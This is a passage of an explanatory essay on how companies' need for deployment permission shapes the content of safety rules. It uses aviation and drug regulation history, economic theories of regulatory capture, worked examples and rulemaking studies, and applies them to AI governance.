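# How developers' demand for deployment permission shapes the content of AI safety rules

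## What deployment permission is, and how to tell a lenient rule from a rigorous or procedural one

Deployment permission is a legal act, such as a licence, an approval, a waiver or a new rule, that a company needs before it may sell or use a product. New medicines and airliners need it, but most software does not. Companies that need permission have a reason to ask governments for safety rules, and they often help write the first ones. Whether rules made this way protect anyone depends on their content, which can vary a good deal even within a single law.

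Aviation is an early American example. In May 1926, the U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* made it unlawful to fly an aircraft in interstate commerce without federal registration and a certificate. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), President Calvin Coolidge signed the law at the urging of industry leaders, who believed that aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal action. The industry faced a sceptical public and had no liability insurance and almost no airports or marked airways, according to *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926* (Downs, 2001).

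The aviation industry was divided over government regulation in the 1920s. Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, called it the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it, but the historian David Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, treats the remark as hyperbole. In late 1925 the trade magazine *Aviation*, now *Aviation Week*, warned manufacturers and operators that strict regulation might seriously affect the growth of commercial flying.

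### Prohibited by default and permitted by default

Before the Act, federal law did not stop anyone from building an aeroplane and selling seats on it. Aircraft were permitted by default, meaning a company could lawfully deploy them unless a rule forbade it. A product is prohibited by default when a company needs permission to deploy it lawfully.

American medicines moved from the first condition to the second after a disaster in 1937, which *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, recounts. The S.E. Massengill company shipped a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The product contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days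 to refuse it. In 1962 Congress extended the period to 180 days and also required proof that the drug works. *Certified Safe* calls such schemes "approval regulation", meaning that a company may not market a product until a regulator has approved it on the basis of experiments.

A company needs a rule more when its product is prohibited by default, because it can't sell until a rule allows it. A drug maker, for example, earns nothing from a finished drug until the FDA approves it, and must pay its staff in the meantime. Airlines could keep flying without a rule in the early 1920s, when, as Downs recounts, Congress failed to pass several aviation bills. A company whose product is permitted by default may still want regulation, perhaps to win public trust or to replace conflicting state laws, but it can sell while it waits and oppose a draft it dislikes without losing its market. Economic models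 of regulation differ on what content a company would ask for when its product is prohibited by default.

The United States has permitted general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, by default, although practice in 2026 has made this less clear. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that the White House order on frontier AI set up voluntary evaluations and disclaimed any licensing regime. Yet OpenAI limited the launch of new models that summer at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites a report that the administration later gave the company a "green light" for the broad release of GPT-5.6. In October, Conner (2026) used the word "licensing" in the *Lawfare* article *The Many Open Questions* to describe a framework that the administration had not yet published. A developer who expects to need such a green light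 has some of the drug maker's urgency, even though the order disclaims licensing.

### From a waiver to a final rule

In the United States, a company whose product isn't allowed under existing rules often begins with a waiver or exemption, which lets one applicant depart from a general rule. The applicant writes the argument that its product is safe, and the agency attaches conditions. Once several companies hold waivers, the conditions the agency has already accepted are a natural starting text for a general rule.

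The agency may next convene a rulemaking committee, as the FAA did for drones. The committee is drawn largely from industry and recommends what the rule should contain. Companies can write whole paragraphs at this stage. The agency then publishes a proposed rule, anyone may send written comments, and the agency must answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. White House staff review the more important drafts before publication, and companies can ask to meet with those staff.

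Text included in a proposed rule has an advantage because it is harder to change substantially later. Courts can strike down a final rule that departs too far from the proposal, since the public had no chance to comment on the new part. An agency that receives a good objection late may therefore have to choose between making a small change and restarting the process. A company that helped draft the proposal has less need to persuade the agency through comments.

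Industry often gets another chance to influence the requirements after the rule is final. Under a performance-based rule, the agency sets the result to be reached and leaves the method to the applicant. It may then accept compliance with a consensus standard as proof that the applicant has reached the result. A consensus standard is a technical document agreed in a private body where industry usually holds the majority. For example, the rule may require an "acceptable" level of reliability, and the standard may set the number that counts as acceptable.

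In 1926 the whole process took about seven months. Much of the language of the House bill came from William MacCracken, a Chicago lawyer. He was general counsel of National Air Transport, an air mail carrier he had helped to organise, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Aviation Regulator*. In August he became the first head of the Aeronautics Branch, the new regulator inside the Department of Commerce. Aviation Week (1926) reported that from 4 October the department held meetings to discuss and revise its proposed regulations, which it had prepared with the Army and Navy air services. Manufacturers, operators and pilots took part, and the rules took effect on 31 December. Under the rules, firms already in business that applied by the deadline could carry on as before until July 1927, according to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr.*

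### Three kinds of rule and one test

A lenient rule would let through a product whose risk exceeds what the regulator accepts elsewhere. A rigorous rule would block a dangerous product, based on evidence that someone other than the applicant checks. A company meets a procedural rule by carrying out and documenting set steps, regardless of how safe the product turns out to be.

A better test of a rule than its length or technical detail is whether anyone can name a dangerous product it would keep off the market. If nobody can, the rule is lenient or procedural, however demanding it looks. The rule must also block the product because it is dangerous. A ten-million-dollar application fee would keep out many dangerous products, but it isn't a safety rule, because it would also keep out every safe product from a small company.

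An invented case shows the test at work. Suppose a city bans self-driving delivery carts from its pavements until they have a permit. It already licenses street-sweeping machines, and accepts that they may fail to stop for a child-sized obstacle once in 1,000 encounters. One company's cart fails once in 50. That cart is the dangerous product, and the city could write its permit rule in any of these versions:

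| Version | What the company must do | Who checks | Chance that the dangerous cart gets a permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | Stop for a child-sized dummy in 10 runs out of 10 | The company | 82% |
| Rigorous | Stop in 3,000 runs out of 3,000 | A laboratory chosen by the city | Practically zero |
| Procedural | Appoint a safety officer, keep a log of hazards, run a stopping test and file the result | A clerk, who confirms that the file is complete | 100%, if the file is complete |

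The lenient and rigorous versions both require a perfect score in a stopping test, but they differ in the number of runs and in who conducts them. The dangerous cart stops 98% of the time, so if each run is independent, it has about an 82% chance of passing ten runs (0.98^10) and far less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing 3,000. The city would choose 3,000 because a cart right at the limit of one failure in 1,000 encounters would then have only a 5% chance of passing.

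The rigorous version of the rule would also reject some safe carts. A cart ten times safer than the city demands would fail the 3,000-run test about 26% of the time. A company that calls such a rule excessive is therefore not necessarily asking for leniency.

The procedural version can also help, because a careful company that keeps a log of hazards may find the fault and repair it. But the rule does not require it to, and a careless company with tidy files gets the same permit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in audits of company accounts, where the US body that inspects auditors has repeatedly raised concerns about box-checking that may miss systemic problems.

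### One law, several kinds of rule

Real laws mix these kinds of rule, sometimes within a sentence. The Air Commerce Act let the Secretary of Commerce demand full details of an aircraft's design, the calculations behind it, and the materials used. A regulator with competent engineers could use that evidence to reject an aircraft with a weak wing. The same subdivision also let the Secretary accept reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer, so the applicant's own staff could do the checking.

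This kind of delegation continued, and Brundage and colleagues describe its consequences for the Boeing 737 MAX. By the time of that aircraft, Boeing was certifying 96% of the parts itself, through employees who were supposed to represent the FAA. In internal surveys, 39% of them reported undue pressure from management. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and in 2020 Congress limited self-certification of safety-critical systems. The technical requirements for airliners were among the strictest anywhere, but the check by someone other than the applicant, which is also part of the definition, failed.

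The test can also be applied directly to the early Aeronautics Branch. According to the FAA, the Branch had issued 9 aircraft type certificates, each covering one design, by mid-1927 and 287 by January 1930. Those figures cannot settle the matter, because they leave out any designs that failed. Better evidence comes from the Fokker F-10, a three-engined airliner. On 31 March 1931 a Fokker lost a wing and crashed in Kansas, killing all eight people aboard, including the football coach Knute Rockne. Aviation Week (1931) reported that on 4 May the Branch temporarily withdrew 35 F-10 and F-10A aircraft from passenger service. TIME added that the order would hold until experts from the department and from Fokker had inspected each one.

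The regulator did take a dangerous product off the market, but only after the deaths, with an emergency order. The Act already required a certificate for such flights, and that requirement had not kept the aircraft out of service. The order still had force. TIME's *Transport* recalled in 1938 that the Fokker plant never recovered from it. On this evidence the entry rule was weak and the power to suspend was strong, and a single verdict on the Act would hide that difference.

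### Why industry authorship does not prove capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry has turned regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a critic must show what the public interest required, that the rule or its enforcement moved away from that, and that the industry caused the move. The fact that a company drafted the rule is, at most, evidence for the third point. Companies know their products better than regulators do, so a regulator that refused their text would often write a worse rule.

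MacCracken's case shows the difficulty. He was an air mail company's lawyer who wrote much of the bill and then ran the agency. Downs credits his lobbying with making the final law stronger than its sponsors in Congress had envisioned, though from a distance his role looks like capture. For a while, the industry's interest in public confidence aligned with the public's interest in safe flights.

They diverged over crash reports. Congress had ordered the department to investigate accidents and "make public" their causes. *The "Rock"* (Johnson, 2000) recounts that MacCracken at first released detailed reports, the industry protested, and the Branch switched to half-yearly statistics that did not reveal the cause of any particular crash. The Secretary of Commerce later admitted to a Senate committee that his department had told the airline involved in an accident what had caused it, and a senator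 asked why the victims' families had not been told. All the elements of capture seem to be present: a statutory duty, industry pressure, and a retreat from the duty soon afterward.

Even so, the officials had a case for secrecy. They argued that witnesses would speak less frankly if lawyers could use their words in court, and that officials could not compel testimony. The Attorney General found that their practice substantially complied with the law. The Branch reversed itself after the Rockne crash, and in 1934 Congress settled the dispute by requiring publication of the reports but barring their use in lawsuits, which conceded part of the officials' argument. Capture is still the more natural explanation for the years of secrecy, mainly because the airlines could see findings that the public could not.

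The aircraft industry's support for regulation also changed once the rules were in place. When sales were weak, manufacturers petitioned MacCracken's successor to let students take lessons without a permit or a physical examination, according to TIME's *AERONAUTICS*. A company's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence of what it will want later.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

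Economic theory can predict which rule a company would prefer, given its costs and rivals, but not which rule it will get. Statistical studies of rulemaking measure how often agencies change their text after hearing from industry, but they cover many rules at once and seldom establish whether a change made anyone less safe. Comparing a committee's draft with the proposed and final rules can help show this, if the researcher checks which dangerous products each changed clause would now allow. The records for drones and commercial space launch make this comparison possible, though the method is slow and covers one industry at a time.

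Medicines offer the best evidence on outcomes, because researchers can follow approved drugs for years and compare the quickly approved ones with the rest. But companies differ in which products they submit for fast approval, so a difference in later harm may not come from the rule. The rules for most AI products are only a few years old, and the evidence on them is mainly permits, drafts and the companies' own proposals, plus a short accident record for products such as robotaxis that already operate in public.

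## Theory: why a company would ask for a rule, and which kind it would want

A company that cannot sell without permission wants a rule soon, but scholars disagree about what it wants the rule to contain. Some economists expect it to ask for requirements that its competitors can't meet. Scholars of drug approval expect it to accept a hard test, because buyers trust whatever passes one. Others expect it to ask for procedures and paperwork. Each prediction depends on how the company makes its money and how long it plans to stay in business, so the same company may want different rules at different times.

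### Rules that keep rivals out

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler treated regulation as something an industry acquires from the state. An industry may seek to use the state's power to coerce, which companies lack, in four ways: to collect a subsidy, to keep out new competitors, to hold back substitute products or to fix prices. A cash subsidy is less attractive than it looks because every new competitor claims a share. Stigler argued that this is why American oil refiners preferred import quotas, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year, to a direct payment. Industries can win such favours in a democracy because each voter loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter.

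Under this theory, the rule a company wants can be strict. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Road damage does not explain the difference, because a heavy truck does the same damage whether or not it competes with a railway.

Stigler also compared weight limits across the states. Limits were looser where farms had many trucks, where roads were good, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, report the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's objection that long railway hauls may simply indicate a thinly populated state, where a heavy truck endangers fewer people. If so, a legislature that cared about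 safety could have produced the same pattern. Carrigan and Coglianese add that the United States deregulated airlines and trucking within a decade or so of Stigler's article, which is hard to explain if the industries controlled their regulators.

Sam Peltzman's formal version of the theory, *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), allows for such defeats. Favours to an industry provoke opposition, so a politician who wants support from both consumers and the industry will give the industry only part of what it asks for. In this version, a rule is usually a compromise, and an industry's gain from it isn't enough to infer capture.

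A rule can also benefit a company while costing it money. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a leading company can profit from a burden that falls more heavily on its competitors, such as a mandatory product standard. Suppose the leader makes a unit for $6 and its rivals for $9. Buyers need some of the rivals' output, so the price is $9 and the leader earns $3 a unit. A new testing rule then adds $1 to the leader's unit cost and $3 to its rivals'. If buyers keep buying, the price rises to $12 and the leader earns $5 a unit.

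Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) showed in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* that a group of companies gains from a costly rule only if the rule raises the price by more than it raises the group's own average cost. In the example, if buyers could switch to a substitute priced at 9, the price would stay at 9 and the leader would lose 1 on every unit.

That condition makes the motive weaker for some new products than for others. A self-driving taxi competes with taxis that have drivers, and a safety rule for self-driving taxis doesn't affect the cost of running the others, so a robotaxi company can't raise its fares much by burdening other robotaxi companies. The maker of a drug for an untreated disease has no existing treatment to compete with. Even there, Salop and colleagues point out that the same regulation can raise profits and make consumers better off, and they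 found little evidence that profit-seeking was the only explanation for food and drug safety laws.

Drug approval shows the mixture. In a later essay, summarised in the Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman observes that large, established companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. That cost comes from the same trials that identify the bad drugs. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to AI, warning that companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Dickinson would rather leave new technology to general law, such as liability for harm. That is a real alternative only for products that are permitted by default, because general law would not lift a prohibition.

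Before the first permit, there is a leader and its followers but no incumbents to protect. In that case, the theory predicts that the leader will ask for a rule that requires a test it has already passed. Whether the public gets a rigorous rule depends on how safe the leader's product is.

A leading company must also decide how much to reveal. Puller (2006) modelled companies under environmental regulation that know their inventions will influence the next standard. A company that shows the regulator a better technique may force its rivals to pay to match it. But the regulator may also tighten the standard for everyone, including the inventor. A company that expects mainly the second result has reason not to disclose its best safety method.

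### Rules that make buyers trust the product

Carpenter, who wrote the FDA history *Reputation and Power* (2010), explains industry's acceptance of strict review differently. Patients and doctors can't judge a new drug by looking at it. If they suspect that many drugs are useless or harmful, they become reluctant to use any of them, and the maker of a good drug loses sales too. A regulator known for refusing bad drugs reduces that suspicion.

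Suppose buyers would pay 100 for a sound drug and nothing for a bad one, half of all new drugs are bad, and a sound drug costs 60 to make. With no review, buyers offer at most 50, so nobody can sell a sound drug at a profit. A weak review that stops one bad drug in five raises the offer to about 56, still less than a sound drug costs to make. A strict review that stops nine in ten raises it to about 91. The honest company therefore wants the strict review, even if it has to pay for part of the testing.

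This argument works only if buyers can tell a strict review from a weak one. If they can't, a company does better with an official seal and an easy test, at least until something goes wrong. The harm must also fall on the buyer. A passenger who distrusts a robotaxi can refuse to ride in it, but a pedestrian has no such leverage over the company. Under this theory, a company therefore has much less reason to accept strict protection for third parties, unless accidents involving them frighten customers or prompt the government to act.

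Carpenter's *Protection without Capture* (2004) presents a mathematical model of product approval in which a regulator can favour large companies and early applicants even when industry does not control it. The regulator favours them because it knows more about them and has its own reputation to protect. Favourable treatment of the first applicant therefore does not prove capture.

### Rules that ask for procedures

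A regulator may have good reasons of its own for choosing a procedural rule. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set them out in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Under management-based regulation, a company must study the risks in its business and write a plan for controlling them. Hadfield and Clark note in *Regulatory Markets* (2026) that in some versions the government or an outside certifier must approve the plan. In food safety, one of Coglianese and Lazer's examples, a company identifies the points in its process where contamination could occur, decides how to control each one, and keeps records.

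Coglianese and Lazer recommend this approach when companies differ too much for one technique to suit them all and the regulator can't measure the result cheaply. If the regulator could measure the result cheaply, a performance-based rule would be better. If the companies were alike, the regulator could tell them which equipment to use. New technologies often meet both conditions at first, so their first rules would be procedural even if no company lobbied for such rules.

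Companies have their own reasons to like such rules. They can predict the cost of complying, and a careful applicant can be sure of passing. But following the procedure can become an end in itself.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how that happens in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination by employers but gave little detail about what they had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Personnel specialists promoted these as legal requirements, and judges came to accept them as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. Edelman called this the endogeneity of law, meaning that the regulated organisations had supplied the content of the rule themselves. On this theory, a strict but vague law can turn procedural years after it passes,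 without any lobbying, through practices that each company adopts in good faith.

A related proposal for AI would have developers write safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) compares industry's influence over safety cases with its influence over specific rules. Industry may find it easier to lobby over a general rule than over the review of each case. But review depends on judgement, so a weak case may pass, and a regulator that never has to specify good practice itself may learn less about the technology. Safety cases could therefore shift industry's influence from the writing of the rule to the review of each case, where outsiders see less of it.

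### A worked example: when the strict rule pays

A simple calculation shows how a company might choose between two rules on money alone. Under a lenient rule, it earns 95 a year, with a 10% chance each year that an accident closes the market for good. A rigorous rule requires testing and repairs that cut its income to 80 but lower the yearly chance of closure to 1%. The company collects its income at the start of each year and, for simplicity, values later income as much as earlier income.

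Under the lenient rule, the company can expect to earn 95 in the first year and 90% of 95 in the second, or about 181 in total, because there is a 10% chance that the market closes before the second year. In general, a company that earns *m* a year, in a market that survives each year with probability *s*, can expect to earn *m*(1 − *s*ⁿ)/(1 − *s*) over *n* years. The last two columns below add one rival of the same kind, whose accidents would close the market for both companies.

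| Years in the market | Lenient rule | Rigorous rule | Lenient rule, with a rival | Rigorous rule, with a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 181 | 159 | 172 | 158 |
| 3 | 257 | 238 | 234 | 235 |
| 5 | 389 | 392 | 326 | 384 |
| 10 | 619 | 765 | 439 | 732 |

A company whose owners plan to sell it in two years prefers the lenient rule. Over five years the two rules are worth nearly the same to a company, and one that expects to be in business for ten should ask for the rigorous rule. If a rival's accident can close the market for everyone, the rigorous rule becomes worth as much as the lenient one after three years instead of five.

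A company may also want a law, rather than just being careful on its own, because of its rivals. In an example with ten companies under the lenient rule, each is free to take the stricter precautions voluntarily. If none does, each can expect about 146 over ten years. A company that takes them alone can expect only 130, because it gives up 15 a year and is still exposed to nine careless rivals. If all ten take them, each can expect about 530, and none would gain by going back. The companies may be failing to take the precautions only because nobody wants to go first, and a binding rule would make them all start at the same time.

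*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reaches a similar result with a fuller model. One company builds a general-purpose AI system, other companies adapt it for particular uses, and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety. The effect depends on how strict the minimum is and which companies must meet it. A strong enough requirement on both kinds of company can leave all of them better off than no regulation would, because it commits each one to do its share of the safety work. A weak requirement on only the adapting companies can make the product less safe.

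Delay, by contrast, weakens the case for the rigorous rule. Suppose that rule takes longer to write or pass, and each month of waiting costs the company 8 in wages and lost sales. The rule's advantage of 146 over ten years would cover about 18 months of extra waiting, but its advantage of 3 over five years would cover less than a fortnight. A rule that takes more than a year is worth nothing to a start-up that will run out of money by then. Many of the companies that ask most urgently for permission are in this position, so urgency is a poor sign that a company wants a strict rule.

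The result also depends on what governments do after an accident. If only one accident in five closed the market, the yearly risk of closure would be 2% under the lenient rule and 0.2% under the rigorous one. The lenient rule would then be worth more to the company even over ten years, by about 869 to 793. The power to suspend a product, which the Aeronautics Branch used against the Fokker airliners in 1931, can therefore change which entry rule a company would ask for. The company counts an accident only as lost income and leaves out the injuries unless someone makes it pay for them.

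### Private regulators and the search for the easiest one

Hadfield and Clark propose letting companies choose their regulator. In their "regulatory markets", the government sets a required result, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Every company covered by the law must hire one of them. Clark works at Anthropic, an AI developer that such a system would regulate.

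Their case starts from two weaknesses in current practice. Governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed AI rules, so they leave the details to private standards bodies that voters can't hold to account. Engineers can safely settle some questions, such as how to keep a steam boiler from exploding, but others, such as what counts as unfair treatment by a hiring program, involve a choice of values. A regulatory market would leave the choice of values to government and give private firms a profit motive to invent better ways of checking compliance. For example, the government might license firms to try to extract help with biological weapons from AI models, and a panel of experts would judge whether each firm's methods justified high confidence in the result.

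Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make the arrangement voluntary. A developer could opt in by having a government-authorised private body certify that it meets a heightened standard of care. In return, it would gain a safe harbour from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misuse its models. Developers that stayed out would remain under existing law. Ball expects government to move too slowly to regulate the most advanced systems by itself, and wants several private bodies to try different methods.

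One objection to letting each company pick its regulator is that companies would hire the most lenient one. In the ten-company example, everyone gains if everyone is strict, but a company that is strict alone loses money. Letting companies pick would bring that problem back.

Hadfield and Clark accept the danger, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Boeing 737 MAX. They answer that private regulators would compete on cost but not by lowering quality, because the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed its targets. This is a good answer where harm is common enough to count, as with car crashes, where a government could compare crash rates among different regulators' clients within a year or two. It is harder to apply to rare disasters. If a lax regulator's clients would cause one disaster every fifty years on average, there is about a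 90% chance that five years would pass without one, leaving the government no bad result to act on. It would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which takes the expertise it lacked to begin with.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how a government should pay private regulators. Good inspection is expensive, so regulators inspect badly unless they have the right incentive. In the model, paying a bounty for each unsafe company they catch doesn't work. Companies behave safely when they see that inspection is good, so the regulators catch nobody, earn no bounties and stop investing in inspection. It works better to pay regulators all the time except when they miss something they should have found, but the government must be able to discover what they missed. The model also assigns each company a regulator, so it leaves out the temptation for companies to shop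 for a lenient one.

Ball says that the proposal includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". But a developer will join a voluntary scheme only if the protection from lawsuits is worth more to it than the cost of certification, so a demanding standard has to offer generous protection. People harmed by a customer's misuse would then be unable to sue the developer. Both proposals also face the problem that only a few companies build the most advanced AI models. Hadfield and Clark say that two or three developers would hardly support a competitive market of regulators.

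### Safety work as an argument against rules

A company that can already sell its product may prefer no binding rule. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how technical safety measures can help it avoid one. Some measures may keep a company's activities outside an existing law. Google, for instance, told the European Union that prioritizing privacy-protecting techniques would make it difficult to show compliance with the data requirements in the draft AI Act. Other measures influence laws that legislators haven't yet written.

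Their main example of the second kind is evaluations, the tests developers run to see whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous in their own safety frameworks, and Anthropic calls them "strong evidence" about a model's skills. But when California considered a bill on the safety of large models in 2024, Anthropic argued that the science of evaluation was too new to justify prescriptive legislation. OpenAI had made a similar point to the US government in 2023 and urged it to help the science mature. Yew and Judge see a loop in which companies treat the tests as good enough to support self-regulation but never as ready for law.

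Yew and Judge don't claim that the safety techniques are ineffective. The companies' two statements can both be true, because a test may be the best evidence available and still be a bad thing to write into law, particularly if it will be out of date in a year. The paper shows that the argument is useful to the companies, but not that it is wrong. A company could make its position more convincing by saying what a test would have to achieve before the law should require it.

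The same argument would hurt a company whose product is prohibited by default. A drug maker that told the FDA clinical trials were too immature to rely on would be arguing against its own approval. Such a company has to insist that good tests exist and that its product passes them. If this account is right, companies' claims about the maturity of safety testing should depend on whether they need permission, even when the science is equally uncertain.

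### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Several of these theories could explain why the market leader supports a strict rule. More specific evidence can distinguish between them, especially the clauses that a company tries to add or remove.

| Motive or mechanism | What the record should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping rivals out | The company asks for requirements that it already meets and its rivals do not, and for exemptions for products already on sale | It supports a rule that costs it more than it costs its rivals |
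| Winning buyers' trust | It accepts checks by outsiders and wants the public to know about refusals | It wants official approval but asks the regulator to keep failures secret |
| The regulator cannot measure the danger | The first rule is procedural, and a performance test replaces it once a good measurement exists | The rule stays procedural long after regulators can measure the result |
| Companies define compliance | Regulators and courts adopt the industry's existing practices as the meaning of a vague duty | They refuse or penalise a company whose paperwork is complete but whose product is dangerous |
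| Avoiding binding rules | It calls testing too immature for law and offers voluntary commitments | It names a test result that it would accept as a legal condition of sale |

Keeping rivals out and winning trust are the hardest motives to tell apart, because either would lead a market leader to welcome a demanding test. A researcher can look for requirements that cost rivals money without catching any dangerous product, such as a minimum number of years in business. A company that only wanted buyers' trust would have little reason to fight for such a requirement. Salop and colleagues suggest excluding the motive of keeping rivals out if a rule could not plausibly have raised rivals' costs enough to increase the company's profits, though this doesn't prove that the rule serves the public.

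The worked example also implies that companies with little cash would ask for speed and accept whatever the rule contains, while companies with long horizons would care more about what their rivals are allowed to do. A researcher could test this by comparing a company's comments before and after a large investment, or before and after its first permit.

Alphabet would be a good test of how the need for permission changes a company's arguments. It owns Waymo, whose robotaxis need permits in California, and Google, whose general-purpose AI models mostly do not. If the need for permission matters as much as the theory implies, the two businesses should differ in how ready they say safety testing is when they write to regulators.

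## Statistical and interview studies: how far industry changes the text of rules

The clauses that companies try to add or remove would help distinguish these theories, and US agencies keep extensive records of these attempts. Researchers can compare a proposed rule with the final one and see which changes commenters had requested. Most statistical studies of industry influence do some version of this, and their findings range from no clear advantage for business to a large one.

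### What business gets from its comments

Marissa Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, read the comments on 11 environmental, road safety and housing rules from three agencies. Companies and trade associations sent most of the comments on the environmental and road safety rules, but Golden found no undue business influence. The agencies seldom made large changes, businesses often disagreed with each other, and officials listened most to commenters who supported the proposal. Because the study covered only 11 rules, though, it could have missed a moderate advantage for business.

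Jason Yackee and Susan Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and reached the opposite conclusion. They scored whether commenters wanted more or less regulation and whether the final rule moved in that direction. They found that business commenters had an important influence on final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew with its share of the comments. But readers can't tell from a score for the direction of a whole rule whether a company won a later filing deadline or the public lost a protection. The correlation also doesn't show whether the businesses were right. An agency that corrects a real mistake after a company points it out will look as if it gave in.

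Outside attention seems to limit this influence. Susan Yackee's *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), a separate study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that attention from Congress constrained interest groups but attention from the President did not. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but much less often when the comment concerned substance. They answered legal objections at the greatest length but rarely changed policy because of them. Counting successful comments therefore exaggerates how much policy changed.

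### Influence before the public sees a proposal

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, began their analysis earlier in the rulemaking process. They studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009, each covering one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. The EPA had logged many of its letters, calls and meetings from the years before each proposal, although the law did not require it to. Law students sorted these contacts by date and by who made them.

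| Average per rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |
| Share of rules on which the group commented | 100% | 48% |

Industry and the EPA exchanged about 86 further communications per rule through formal requests for information. The EPA took about four years on average to develop a proposal and another year and a half to finalize it, so most of the work took place before the public could comment.

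The students then coded the changes that the EPA described as significant, about 13 per rule. Of these changes, 83% weakened the rule, usually by removing a requirement. The EPA rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

These figures are less reliable than the contact counts. The students often disagreed about how to code a change, and on one category their reliability score fell to 0.36, although the researchers wanted at least 0.75. The coding also couldn't distinguish large changes from small ones, though fewer than 20% of the changes concerned only paperwork or deadlines. The EPA did not usually name the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every weakening.

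The 83% has two other possible explanations. Deleting a requirement is legally safer than adding one that the public had no chance to comment on. The EPA may also have proposed more than it wanted, expecting industry to bargain it down. Wagner and colleagues doubt the second explanation, because a court reviews each objection separately and gives an agency no credit for compromising with industry.

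Interviews help explain why companies get involved so early. Cary Coglianese, whose work with Lazer appears above, interviewed more than 40 EPA officials and other participants for an earlier dissertation, and Wagner and colleagues quote several of them. One corporate official spent about nine months turning the company's own design and operating practices into a 300-page draft regulation, then gave it to the EPA before the agency had really begun. The official said the draft had "a tremendous impact". An EPA official wanted industry involved early because staff working from textbooks would write ridiculous rules. Both accounts are credible, and both describe influence that a comparison of the proposed and final texts would miss.

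In an invented example, an industry and a consumer group each want ten things from a rule. The industry gets eight of them into the proposal, asks for the other two in its comments and gets one. The consumer group first hears of the rule when the proposal is published, asks for all ten in its comments and gets five. A researcher who studied only the comments would find a 50% success rate for both, although the industry got nine of the ten things it wanted.

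Studies that measure changes in a rule's text also miss influence exerted through advisory committees and standards bodies. The members of the FAA's drone committee, for instance, voted on their recommendations before the agency published a proposal. When a standards body later supplies a number that a vague requirement leaves out, the rule's text does not change. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was likewise developed in drafting groups, outside the text of the AI Act.

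Lobbyists can also try to change a rule during White House review. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rule, and change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups did. The study used a statistical model to adjust for the fact that groups choose which rules to lobby on. This can reduce the resulting bias but not remove it, since business may lobby hardest where it already expects to succeed.

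### Rules that the parties negotiate

In the 1980s and 1990s, some agencies tried to make these early contacts public through negotiated rulemaking. In this process, the agency invites representatives of the affected parties, including public-interest groups, to agree on a text before it publishes a proposal. Supporters expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits.

In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested whether negotiating rules saves time and reduces lawsuits, looking mainly at the EPA. Negotiated rules took about as long to finish as other significant EPA rules. Opponents challenged half of them in court, compared with about a quarter of the agency's significant rules in general. The lawsuit figure comes from only a dozen finished EPA rules, and agencies chose which rules to negotiate. Philip Harter, a leading advocate of the procedure, replied that Coglianese had counted minor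 challenges the same as serious ones.

Neither Coglianese's figures nor Harter's reply establishes whether negotiated rules were stricter or more lenient. The lawsuits suggest that people outside a committee may not accept its consensus, and that even its members may stop agreeing once they read the final wording. An agency that relies on a committee's draft still has to find out for itself who would bear the risk.

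### Why the counts disagree

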